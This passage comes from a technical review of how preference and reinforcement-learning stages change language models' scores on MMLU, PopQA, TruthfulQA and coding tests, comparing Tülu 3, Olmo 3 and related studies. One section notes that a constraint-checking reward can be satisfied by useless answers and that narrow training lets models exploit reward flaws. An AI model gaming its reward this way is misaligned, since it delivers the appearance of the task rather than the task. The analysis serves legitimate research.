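| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | +2.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

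None of the Tülu 3 models clearly improved on PopQA. The 70-billion-parameter model, which had the largest MMLU gain in the table, lost 2.3 points on PopQA. The retest of the 8-billion-parameter model showed a PopQA gain of 0.7 points, but the original test of the same two models showed none. PopQA has 14,267 questions, about as many as MMLU, so small changes are about as hard to tell from noise as they are on MMLU.

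PopQA and MMLU cover different facts, which limits the comparison. PopQA includes many obscure people and works, while MMLU covers textbook subjects, so a model could learn some chemistry without scoring higher on PopQA. A model can also earn points on MMLU with partial knowledge, because if it can rule out two of the four options, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

A model can score higher than another on MMLU but much lower on PopQA. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct scored 69.5% on MMLU and 15.7% on PopQA, while Tülu 3 8B after SFT scored 66.1% and 29.6%. Some of the PopQA gap may come from answer format, because Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their own comparisons to models that did not follow the solved examples in the prompt.

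The Olmo 3 Instruct models gained more on PopQA than on MMLU during preference training, then lost much or all of that PopQA gain during RLVR. If these changes reflected only facts learned and forgotten, the 7-billion-parameter model would have learned about 600 answers during preference training and forgotten about 940 during RLVR, while its MMLU score stayed at 69.1%. It is hard to believe that RLVR erased so many facts when its 172,000 prompts included 64,000 on mathematics, 38,000 on following constraints and 20,000 on coding. Some forgetting is possible, since the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning recipe omits the KL penalty that would keep a model close to its starting point, but a change in how the model handles short factual questions is a simpler explanation.

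Differences in willingness to guess could produce swings of this size. Suppose a model can answer 15% of the questions correctly with high confidence and has partly learned the answers to another 20%, on which its best guess is right one time in four. It scores 15% if it answers only the first group and 20% if it also guesses on the second, with the same facts stored.

Preference data can make a model more or less likely to answer when it is unsure. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated the honesty of each answer on a scale that gives "I don't know" 3 points out of 5 and a confident but entirely wrong answer 1. This rewards a model for declining when it is unsure, which lowers its PopQA score and may have contributed to the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. A judge that favoured confident, detailed answers would have the opposite effect. The PopQA totals count refusals and wrong answers alike, so they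 cannot show which effect occurred.

Another Olmo 3 result suggests that a finished model can store facts that it doesn't produce when tested. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B answers 30.9% of PopQA questions correctly and the Instruct model answers 25.0%, although both come from the same pretrained model. Post-training is unlikely to have taught the Think model about 840 extra obscure facts. The Think model more plausibly recalled them because it reasons at length before answering.

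The Olmo 3 team also reports scores for its Instruct models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Those models could use search tools, so the scores do not measure memory.

### The same models under different scoring

Testing one model in several ways holds its knowledge fixed, so any difference in score must come from the test. Lambert and colleagues did this when they were choosing their MMLU prompt. They tried four prompts on Tülu 3 8B before and after DPO:

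| Prompt | SFT | DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved questions, no reasoning | 62.1 | 64.4 | +2.3 |
| Summarize the reasoning, then give a letter | 65.6 | 68.8 | +3.2 |
| Reason step by step, first wording | 62.5 | 57.8 | −4.7 |
| Reason step by step, second wording | 65.2 | 67.4 | +2.2 |

The gain of 2.3 points without reasoning is the most informative result. The model writes no explanation in that setting, so the gain can't come from longer reasoning or a tidier closing phrase. DPO must have changed how the model ranks the options. The gain is 0.9 points larger with the summary prompt, which became the standard one for Tülu 3. This difference is roughly two standard errors, so written reasoning probably adds a little to the effect of DPO.

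Relying on a single prompt format can mislead. Both step-by-step prompts call for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, yet the DPO model scored 57.8% with one and 67.4% with the other. An evaluator who used only the lower-scoring prompt would have concluded that DPO did serious damage.

Comparing separate studies suggests that scoring has a larger effect, but this comparison is less reliable. The Tülu 3 pairs added 1.2 points when Djuhera and colleagues used five solved questions and option scoring, and 3.7 when Geng and colleagues used the summary prompt. However, Djuhera and colleagues trained their own models, while Geng and colleagues tested the released ones. In the prompt trial, which used the same models throughout, scoring made a difference of only 0.9 points. Differences between the models or their training could therefore explain much of the 2.5-point gap between the studies.

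A breakdown of the DPO gain by subject would help to separate reasoning from recall. Gains mainly in physics and statistics would suggest better calculation, while gains in history or anatomy would suggest better recall. Lambert and colleagues report a related comparison, in which the summary prompt beat the prompt without reasoning in 74.1% of subjects for the SFT model and 81.0% for the DPO model. Only a minority of MMLU's 57 subjects depend heavily on calculation, so the summary prompt must also help in many subjects that mainly test recall.

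Option scoring has a weakness of its own with chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the letter to which a model gives the highest probability at the start of its answer with the option it names in the text it goes on to write. These are the MMLU scores without solved examples:

| Model | Most probable first letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
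| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

A chat model may open with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", so the probabilities of the letters at the first position are a poor guide to the option it will name. *My Answer is C* (2024) finds that first-token scores misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write. In its experiments, these scores were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. Refusals also cause mismatches, because option scoring picks a letter even when the model would decline to answer a question on a sensitive topic.

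The gaps mean that preference training could lower an option-scored result, or hide a gain, by changing how the model begins its answers. They do not isolate the effect of preference training, because these are finished chat models that have also been through other training stages. Solved examples in the prompt should reduce the problem by showing the model that the answer is a single letter. The flat five-shot results in the dataset comparisons are therefore less suspect than similar results without examples would be.

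### Whether training can improve recall

If a pretrained model stores many facts that it fails to produce, further training could raise its knowledge score without teaching it new facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* with factual questions that the models had to answer without reasoning. They trained three instruction-tuned models on questions from each dataset and removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question.

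The team compared SFT and DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For DPO, they used the correct answer as the chosen one and the model's most frequent wrong answer in 16 attempts as the rejected one. The table shows results for PopQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

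| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | OLMo 2 7B, PopQA | Qwen 2.5 7B, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | OLMo 2 7B, NQ | Qwen 2.5 7B, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.52 | 21.07 | 16.96 | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 |
| SFT | 29.52 | 25.74 | 22.07 | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 |
| DPO | 24.49 | 21.28 | 17.82 | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 |
| GRPO | 31.44 | 27.48 | 22.27 | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 |

DPO added less than a point on PopQA for every model, even though each chosen answer was a correct fact. Chat pairs rarely differ by a single fact, so they are less likely to improve recall. But the PopQA result is weak evidence that DPO cannot improve recall. On Natural Questions, accuracy stayed flat even on the questions used for training, so the DPO training may have been too light, and different settings might have had a larger effect.

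GRPO raised scores by 5 to 8 points on PopQA and 13 to 16 on Natural Questions, and it seems to have done so mostly by making stored facts easier to produce. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions the model initially got wrong, GRPO corrected about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, but only 6 to 13% of those where none had been. After training, the model succeeded as often with one or two attempts as it had with 16 or 32 before, but with 256 attempts the success rates before and after training were much closer. GRPO did not consistently improve scores on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4 to 5% and so had few correct answers to reinforce.

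Easier grading may explain part of the improvement. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers, and the team checked it against human graders on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, while the humans accepted 56 and 64. In this small sample, the gain was 14 points by the judge's grades but 8 by the humans', because the judge rejected fewer correct answers after training. Training seems to have made answers clearer as well as more often correct.

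*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also argues that reinforcement learning improves access to existing knowledge. According to the paper, instruction-tuned models often try to recall a fact directly and fail, while models trained with reinforcement learning work towards it through related categories. In one experiment, training on some facts improved the model's recall of other common facts that it had previously failed to produce.

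Reasoning helps models recall facts even without extra training. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models did 6.9% worse on average at factual questions when the prompt forced them to skip their reasoning. Models can learn to reason before answering from preference pairs. Geng and colleagues found pairs in their data in which the chosen answer gives reasoning before the result and the rejected one gives only the result. Training on such pairs could raise an MMLU score even in subjects that involve no calculation.

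Recall, like MMLU scores, can improve without a more knowledgeable teacher. In another experiment, the same team trained Tülu 3 8B to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores much lower than Tülu 3 on PopQA, over answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's PopQA score rose from 29.6% to 31.7%, and its MMLU score from 66.1% to 69.4%. Qwen's answers may have contained a few facts that Tülu 3 had not learned, but the PopQA gain more likely came from a change in how Tülu 3 uses the knowledge it already had.

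The GRPO experiments rewarded factual correctness, and PPO with the same reward did about as well. PPO had brought no such benefit on MMLU when Ivison and colleagues used general preference data, so the reward probably matters more than the algorithm. Rewarding correct facts trains recall more directly than rewarding pleasing chat answers does.

### Why TruthfulQA rises so much

TruthfulQA scores often rise by around ten points after preference training, far more than scores on MMLU or PopQA. During the preference stage, the TruthfulQA score of Tülu 3 8B rose from 46.8% to 56.1% and that of Tülu 3 70B from 55.7% to 67.9%, while their PopQA scores stayed level or fell.

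Lambert and colleagues used a multiple-choice version called MC2, in which each question has several true and several false answers. The score for a question $q$ is the share of probability that the model gives to the true ones:

$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a\in T} p(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in T} p(a\mid q) + \sum_{a\in F} p(a\mid q)}$$

where $T$ is the set of true answers, $F$ is the set of false ones, and $p(a\mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer $a$. Suppose the true answers have 47% of the total. If training makes each of them 1.5 times as probable relative to the false ones, the score rises to 57%. That is a change of only 0.4 in log-probability, which is small for a method that works by changing the probabilities of whole answers.

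A change in tone alone could raise a model's TruthfulQA score. The false answers in TruthfulQA typically assert a popular misconception, while many of the true ones deny it or add a qualification. The honesty scale for Tülu 3 penalizes confident errors, so it favours such cautious answers. Caution that lowers a model's PopQA score can therefore raise its TruthfulQA score.

A model may not even need to become more cautious to score higher, since the code-only data of Djuhera and colleagues also raised Llama's score sharply, though not Qwen's. The questions are about claims that people often repeat, so any training that makes a model less likely to repeat them can raise its score.

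Geng and colleagues ran a more controlled test. In their main dataset, the larger of two Qwen models always supplied the chosen answer. They then kept the same prompts and answers but had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair. Its choice matched the original in 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices scored 62.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels. Its MMLU score was only 0.5 points higher, and its PopQA score was 0.2 points lower. Because the answers were the same, the 4.7-point difference on TruthfulQA came from GPT-4o's preferences about how to answer, which had almost no effect on recall.

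## Experiments that change the subjects of the training prompts

Several teams have changed the subjects of their training prompts, and their results often conflict with one possible explanation for flat MMLU scores. According to this explanation, general chat datasets contain few questions about subjects such as anatomy or contract law, so training misses most of what the exam covers. If that is right, adding prompts on a subject should raise scores in that subject, removing them should lower those scores, and a broad set of prompts should beat a narrow set of the same size. Instead, the gains and losses frequently appear in a different subject from the one the team changed.

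### Prompts matched to a mathematics test

PPO allows an experiment to change only the prompts, because the reward model can stay the same. Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on each of three sets of prompts: questions from the GSM8K training set, mathematics questions from other datasets, and 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback. They repeated the comparison with four reward models. At each of two sizes, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, one reward model was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture of six preference datasets.

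Before this training, the model solved 46% of the GSM8K test. After PPO on GSM8K training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best version solved 62%. PPO used the questions without their answers, so the model improved by generating solutions and training on the reward model's scores.

General prompts can produce much of the same gain. The score reached 58% with 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts and a large reward model. Mathematics questions from other datasets helped less than questions from GSM8K. The small reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with any other prompts, probably because it had not learned to judge answers to unfamiliar questions. Matching the subject therefore helped most when the prompts came from the same source as the test and the reward model could grade the answers.

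The team then tested the idea on general ability. They added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback, and randomly drew 60,908 prompts from the combined set to keep the total the same.

| Reward model | GSM8K, original prompts | GSM8K, remixed | Coding, original | Coding, remixed | Overall, original | Overall, remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
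| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The four changes in GSM8K score average exactly zero, and the overall score fell slightly every time. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so extra mathematics and code prompts only displaced other useful ones.

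Changing the prompts hardly affected MMLU either. With the large UltraFeedback reward model, the score was 55.4% before training, 55.4% after training with the original prompts and 55.3% with the remixed ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the remixed prompts instead of the original ones lowered the average of two written reasoning tests from 60.8% to 40.6%, but it lowered MMLU, which tests knowledge by scoring answer options, by only 0.2 points, to 58.3%.

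### Single sources from UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback combines prompts from six sources, and Ivison and colleagues also trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each source separately. For a different purpose, they made three subsets of 10,000 prompts from the whole dataset, one with answers from only the strongest models, one from only the middle models and one from only the weakest. These mixed-source subsets can be compared with single-source sets of nearly equal size.

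| Prompts | Pairs | MMLU | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 55.4 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 55.2 | 49.2 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 55.4 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 55.5 | 47.8 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
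| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 55.4 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 55.3 | 49.4 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| Mixed, strong models' answers | 10,000 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Mixed, middle models' answers | 10,000 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Mixed, weak models' answers | 10,000 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

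Every MMLU score lies within 0.2 points of the starting model's. The full dataset scored no higher than FLAN alone, though it should have beaten its parts if narrow prompts were keeping MMLU scores down. FLAN's classic language tasks did not raise the score either, even though they are closer to exam questions than ordinary chat is.

The full dataset did better than any single source on reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and the overall average, but not on coding or safety. Ivison and colleagues take this as evidence that variety helps, noting that different sources did best in different categories. But the full dataset is also about three times as large as the largest source, which could explain much of its advantage. At about 10,000 pairs, the mixed subsets scored between 57.3 and 58.1 overall, no better than Evol-Instruct at 58.1 or UltraChat at 58.6. This comparison is imperfect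 because each mixed subset drew its answers from a restricted group of models.

The 811 prompts in the TruthfulQA subset came from the benchmark itself, but the truthfulness score fell by 0.9 points after training on them. The model may have changed too little to benefit because the subset has so few pairs. Training on FLAN prompts, which have no special connection to the benchmark, raised the same score by 5.8 points.

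### Adding and removing subjects in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* reports the most detailed experiments on prompt subjects. Its base mixture had 100,000 prompts, sampled evenly from the paper's prompt pool except that ordinary conversations from WildChat could make up at most 35%. One set of runs removed one subject at a time from this mixture. Another set combined 50,000 prompts from the base mixture with 50,000 from a single subject.

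The table includes AGIEval, which uses questions from standardized exams such as the SAT and LSAT, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems harder than those in HumanEval.

| Preference prompts | MMLU | GPQA | AGIEval | MATH | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.3 | 29.9 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
| Base mixture | 68.1 | 32.1 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
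| Without code | 64.7 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 40.6 |
| Without mathematics | 67.8 | 33.0 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 42.9 |
| Without science | 66.4 | 31.7 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| Without chat | 67.1 | 30.6 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 39.3 |
| Without instruction following | 66.1 | 29.5 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 34.8 |
| Without safety | 66.3 | 34.2 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 35.4 |
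| Without miscellaneous prompts | 66.6 | 29.7 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 31.2 |
| Half code | 67.7 | 31.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 36.3 |
| Half mathematics | 67.5 | 29.5 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 42.6 |
| Half chat | 67.0 | 30.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 |

The code results show the clearest mismatch between the subject of the training prompts and the skills that improved. Adding code prompts lowered HumanEval from 68.5% to 51.7%, while LiveCodeBench rose by a point. Removing code prompts lowered HumanEval by only 2.6 points, but removing safety prompts lowered it by 17.5 points. Examples of refusing harmful requests seem unlikely to teach programming. A more plausible cause is a change in how the model presents its programs, such as extra text that the grader mishandles, although the team did not test this.

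Mathematics shows the same mismatch, but with smaller swings. The base mixture raised MATH scores by 11.1 points, and the mixture without mathematics prompts raised them by 11.0. Making half of the prompts mathematical reduced the gain to 10.2. The model could therefore learn what helped it with competition problems from prompts on other subjects.

The MMLU scores are the best evidence in these experiments that variety of subjects matters. Training on the base mixture raised the score by 1.8 points. All seven mixtures with a subject removed scored lower than the base mixture, and their average of 66.4% is almost the same as the starting score. Chance can explain a difference of about one point between two separately trained models on this test, but five of the seven trailed the base mixture by more than that.

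Removing code prompts lowered the MMLU score by 3.4 points, twice as much as removing science prompts. Removing safety prompts lowered it about as much as removing science prompts. Few MMLU questions involve programming, and even fewer involve refusing a request, so the size of the drops doesn't match how often each subject appears on the exam.

The seven runs also resemble one another too closely. All seven scored below the base mixture on MMLU, HumanEval and AlpacaEval 2, but all scored above it on BIG-Bench Hard, and six scored above it on AGIEval. A lack of variety should not lower scores on MMLU and raise them on AGIEval, since both are based on exams. Part of the pattern may come from comparing all seven with a single base run, which may have scored unusually well on some tests. If removing a subject also left fewer pairs, the amount of training would differ too.

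The mixtures with extra code, mathematics or chat avoid the size problem. On MMLU, all three scored 0.7 to 1.4 points above the starting model but 0.4 to 1.1 points below the base mixture. Concentrating half the prompts on one of these subjects therefore did not improve on the base mixture, but it did little harm to MMLU scores. The team did not publish a version with extra science, and no run added prompts in law, history or medicine.

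*Olmo 3* concludes that every subject was useful but that the best proportions are hard to find, because the subject of a prompt does not reliably match the area that improves. One reason is that a preference pair mainly teaches the difference between its two answers, which may have little to do with the prompt's subject.

With supervised fine-tuning, gains matched the subjects of the training examples more closely. In a similar experiment with an earlier model, the same team added examples from one category at a time to a base set of 100,000 examples. Mathematics examples raised MATH from 6.6% to 14.2%, examples with checkable constraints raised IFEval from 61.7% to 74.1%, and WildChat examples raised AlpacaEval from 5.8% to 19.2%. Science examples raised MMLU the most, from 50.0% to 53.4%.

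All of these additions made the training sets larger, but the gains still differed by subject. Choosing subjects worked better for SFT, possibly because SFT trains the model to imitate the whole content of an answer, whereas preference training mostly uses the contrast with another answer.

A higher MMLU score does not necessarily mean that a model knows more. For a model trained to write out long reasoning, adding instruction-following examples to the training raised MMLU from 52.4% to 64.1%. Those examples taught almost none of the facts on the exam, so the model must have become better at giving answers in a usable form.

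### Reinforcement learning on one kind of task

The harm from narrow training is clearer in reinforcement learning. After SFT, *Olmo 3* trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model only on instructions with checkable constraints. As the model's IFEval score rose, its AlpacaEval score fell. A run on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

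The reward explains much of this result. For a constrained instruction, the model receives a reward of 1 if a program finds that the answer meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise. If the only constraint is to write three paragraphs, an answer with three useless paragraphs receives a reward of 1. In the mixed run, a judge model also scored answers to chat prompts, and this direct reward for chat quality is part of why the mixture protected it.

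Separate runs on chat, instruction following and mathematics all earned higher training rewards than the mixed run on the same kinds of task, but the higher rewards did not always improve test scores. The team suggests that mixing makes the model less likely to exploit flaws in a reward. However, when the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, a mixed run improved several abilities at once but made less progress on each than a run devoted to that ability.

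These experiments show that narrow training can damage an ability that the reward does not measure. They do not include MMLU scores, and a multiple-choice knowledge test may be less vulnerable than chat. The remixed prompts of Ivison and colleagues, for example, disrupted written reasoning far more than MMLU. Code-only preference data did lower knowledge scores on some models, but avoiding such a loss would not by itself raise the scores.

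### Training on mathematics alone

Mathematics is a useful subject for testing transfer because programs can check the answers and MMLU includes several mathematics subjects. The evidence for transfer from mathematics to MMLU is weak. Training on PRM800k, the mathematics-only dataset in the comparison of 14 datasets, had no visible effect on MMLU scores, but the dataset had only 6,949 pairs, and a larger one might have a larger effect.

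The SFT experiments in *Olmo 3* give a similar result with more data. Adding mathematics examples raised GSM8K by 9.6 points and MATH by 7.6, but left MMLU almost unchanged, at 49.9% compared with 50.0% before. GPQA rose by 4 points, though this gain is less certain because the test is small. IFEval fell by 7.7 points and BIG-Bench Hard by 5.6.

The same team also ran reinforcement learning on 13,300 mathematics problems, starting from the pretrained model. Scores on AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose substantially. The team describes AIME as a test outside the training domain because they had removed overlapping questions, but AIME is still a mathematics test, so the result does not show whether the model also improved at history or biology.

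Some development trials suggest a wider benefit. In runs on individual datasets, mathematics and instruction-following data seemed the most effective, and the team gave them slightly more weight in the final mixture. For the Instruct model, however, training first on mathematics alone and then on a mixture without it gave worse results than training on everything together. The evidence so far supports including mathematics in a mixture, but not relying on it to raise scores in other subjects.

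### Medical and reasoning pairs

Training on preference pairs in a subject that MMLU covers tests the subject explanation more directly. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 33,000 examples from UltraMedical-Preference, a medical dataset. They tested the model on six MMLU subjects and three medical benchmarks: MedQA and MedMCQA, which consist of exam questions, and PubMedQA, which consists of questions to be answered yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract.

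They also made a second version of the data in which GPT-4o rewrote unclear prompts and the model answered them again.

| Test | Starting model | Medical pairs | Medical pairs, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 59.2 | 66.0 | 69.4 |
| MMLU, medical genetics | 71.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| MMLU, anatomy | 55.6 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 59.2 | 60.7 | 58.8 |
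| MMLU, college biology | 61.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, college medicine | 57.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| MedQA | 51.5 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| MedMCQA | 48.6 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| PubMedQA | 2.2 | 19.6 | 25.4 |

The six MMLU subjects contain 1,089 questions. Weighted by the number of questions, the score rose from 60.0% to 62.3% with the original prompts, or 25 more correct answers. If 10% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the standard error of that change would be about one point, so the gain is probably real. It is larger than the effect of most general chat datasets on the whole of MMLU. Scores on individual subjects are much noisier. Medical genetics has only 100 questions, so its 9-point loss means nine fewer correct answers.

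The gain is largest on PubMedQA, but it gives the least evidence about medical knowledge. Guessing among three options would earn about 33%, so the starting model's score of 2.2% means it almost never gave an answer the grader could recognize. Much of the improvement must have come from a change in answer format.

Rewriting the prompts brought the weighted MMLU score to 63.4%. The model gave 12 more correct answers than after training on the original prompts, too few to be sure of an improvement. In this version, the model in training wrote both answers in each pair and a reward model chose the better one, so the chosen answers could not supply facts that the model had never stored. Any gain in medical knowledge would have had to come from better use of facts it already stored.

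Lee and colleagues compare their model with the starting model, which shows the effect of the medical training. But general preference pairs might have raised the medical scores just as much. To isolate the effect of the medical subject, they would need one more run, with the same number of general pairs and the same tests. They did train the same kind of model on UltraFeedback, but measured only its chat quality.

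The evidence on reasoning data is even less complete. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on UltraInteract, a preference dataset of reasoning problems, and tested it on GSM8K. The model scored 27.5% with DPO and 30.0% with their own variant, which limits the influence of the rejected answer. With two other variants, it scored 26.9% and 29.0%.

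Cho and colleagues do not give a GSM8K score for the model before preference training, and they did not run the same test after training on general data. Their experiment therefore compares methods but can't show whether the subjects of the prompts matter. Even that comparison is uncertain, because they trained each version only once and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

### Transfer between domains outside exams

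Some evidence on narrow training comes from tasks where no exam is involved. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models in one domain and tested them in another. They compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on three tasks:

- summarization, from informal Reddit posts to news articles;
- helpful answers, from engineering questions to cooking questions;
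- safety, from cybercrime to violence and physical harm.

A judge model compared each summary with a reference summary of the same text. The table gives the share of comparisons that Llama 3.1 8B won when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit posts.

| Training on Reddit posts | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
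| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

On news, DPO scored 22 points higher than SFT and within a point of GRPO. Its gap is large because it improved even more on Reddit. Training on one domain did transfer to another, although only part of the gain carried over. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods using a fixed set of pairs specialize too much in their training domain, while GRPO avoids this, but the gap alone makes DPO look worse than it is.

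The result also depended on the model. On Olmo 3 7B, DPO's gap was 1.0 point after SFT on Reddit posts, 20.9 points after SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles, and 30.6 points after SFT on news articles alone.

A further experiment separated the effect of the data's domain from the effect of answer quality. A larger model wrote the chosen answers, first for Reddit posts and then for news articles. With DPO on Llama, the better answers to Reddit posts raised the news score from 58.1% to 62.9%, and the same model's answers for news articles raised it to 78.5%. Matching the domain therefore raised the score about three times as much as improving the answers did. A tenth of the news data was enough to reach 77.1%, so the amount of data was not responsible for the gain.

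This is strong evidence that matching the domain can matter, but the domain here includes a style of writing. After training on the teacher's news summaries, the model followed a fixed pattern in about 10% of its summaries, with phrases such as "The article discusses" and "The article also recommends", compared with 0.2% of summaries by people or by models trained on Reddit posts. Learning the style of news summary that the judge prefers is easier than learning a subject such as anatomy.

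Transfer was often stronger on the other two tasks, where scores on engineering and cooking questions usually differed by less than 8 points. A judge told to penalize the wrong kind of expertise gave lower scores. The DPO model's cooking score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, because models trained on engineering questions tended to discuss food as an engineering problem.

Applying KTO directly to the pretrained Olmo 3 7B raised the share of safe answers on cybercrime from 35.9% to 74.5%. The share also rose from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence and physical harm, which the KTO training had not covered. Refusing a harmful request is much the same behaviour in both domains, so a model can transfer it from one to the other. MMLU also rewards some general behaviours, such as comparing the options carefully, but knowing the facts of one subject does not give a model the facts of another. Karouzos and colleagues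 did not test MMLU or any other knowledge exam.

### The experiment that is missing

Narrow prompt subjects explain at most part of why MMLU scores stay flat. In the UltraFeedback experiments, making the prompts narrower or broader did not change the score. In *Olmo 3*, a varied mixture did better than narrower ones, but the narrower mixtures' losses did not match the subjects they were missing. Given the medical result, preference pairs in exam subjects may still add a point or two. UltraMix cannot settle the question because it changed both the quality of the pairs and the mix of tasks.

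A decisive experiment would change only the subjects of the prompts. One version of a dataset could replace 20,000 general prompts with questions on MMLU subjects such as law, history, medicine and the sciences, excluding any that overlap with the test. A control version would replace the same 20,000 with other general prompts. Both versions would need the same answer-writing models, the same judge and the same contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The researchers would tune the training settings separately for each version, with the same number of trials.

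Researchers could add prompts about law and history but not chemistry or biology. A gain limited to law and history would suggest that the subject matter caused it, while an equal gain in all four would suggest a general change in how the model answers. Training only on pairs in which the chosen answer is factually correct would then show whether the facts matter or whether practice with the subject is enough.

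The cost would be moderate. Using the earlier estimates of 0.25 points for variation between training runs and 0.19 for the choice of questions, three runs of each version would give a standard error for the difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2 + 0.25^2}{3} + 0.19^2} \approx 0.28$$

points under option scoring. Six training runs could therefore detect a difference of about 0.6 points on the whole exam. Differences between individual subjects would need to be larger, because most subjects have only a few hundred questions or fewer.

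## Experiments that change the pairs of answers

If a model learns mainly from the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, changing the answers while keeping the same prompts should change the result. In experiments that did this, MMLU gains grew, shrank or turned into losses, so the answers clearly matter. But most of the experiments used a broad set of prompts, so they do not show that broad coverage is unnecessary.

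### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

Geng and colleagues propose that a model can improve by training on pairs of answers worse than its own, as long as one answer in each pair is better than the other. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the gap in quality.

The simplest experiment measured formatting. When prompts asked for bolded sections, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9. SFT on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated its examples. DPO with three-section answers chosen over two-section answers raised it to 81.1, and in one sample nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs in which both answers had three sections left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. DPO moved the average in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected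 answers, past the number of sections in either one.

The team then tested general ability with a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They removed all answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a third model whose Chatbot Arena rating was above that of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, once with DPO on the pairs and once with SFT on the chosen answers alone.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B, eight tests | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, eight tests |
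|---|---|---|---|---|
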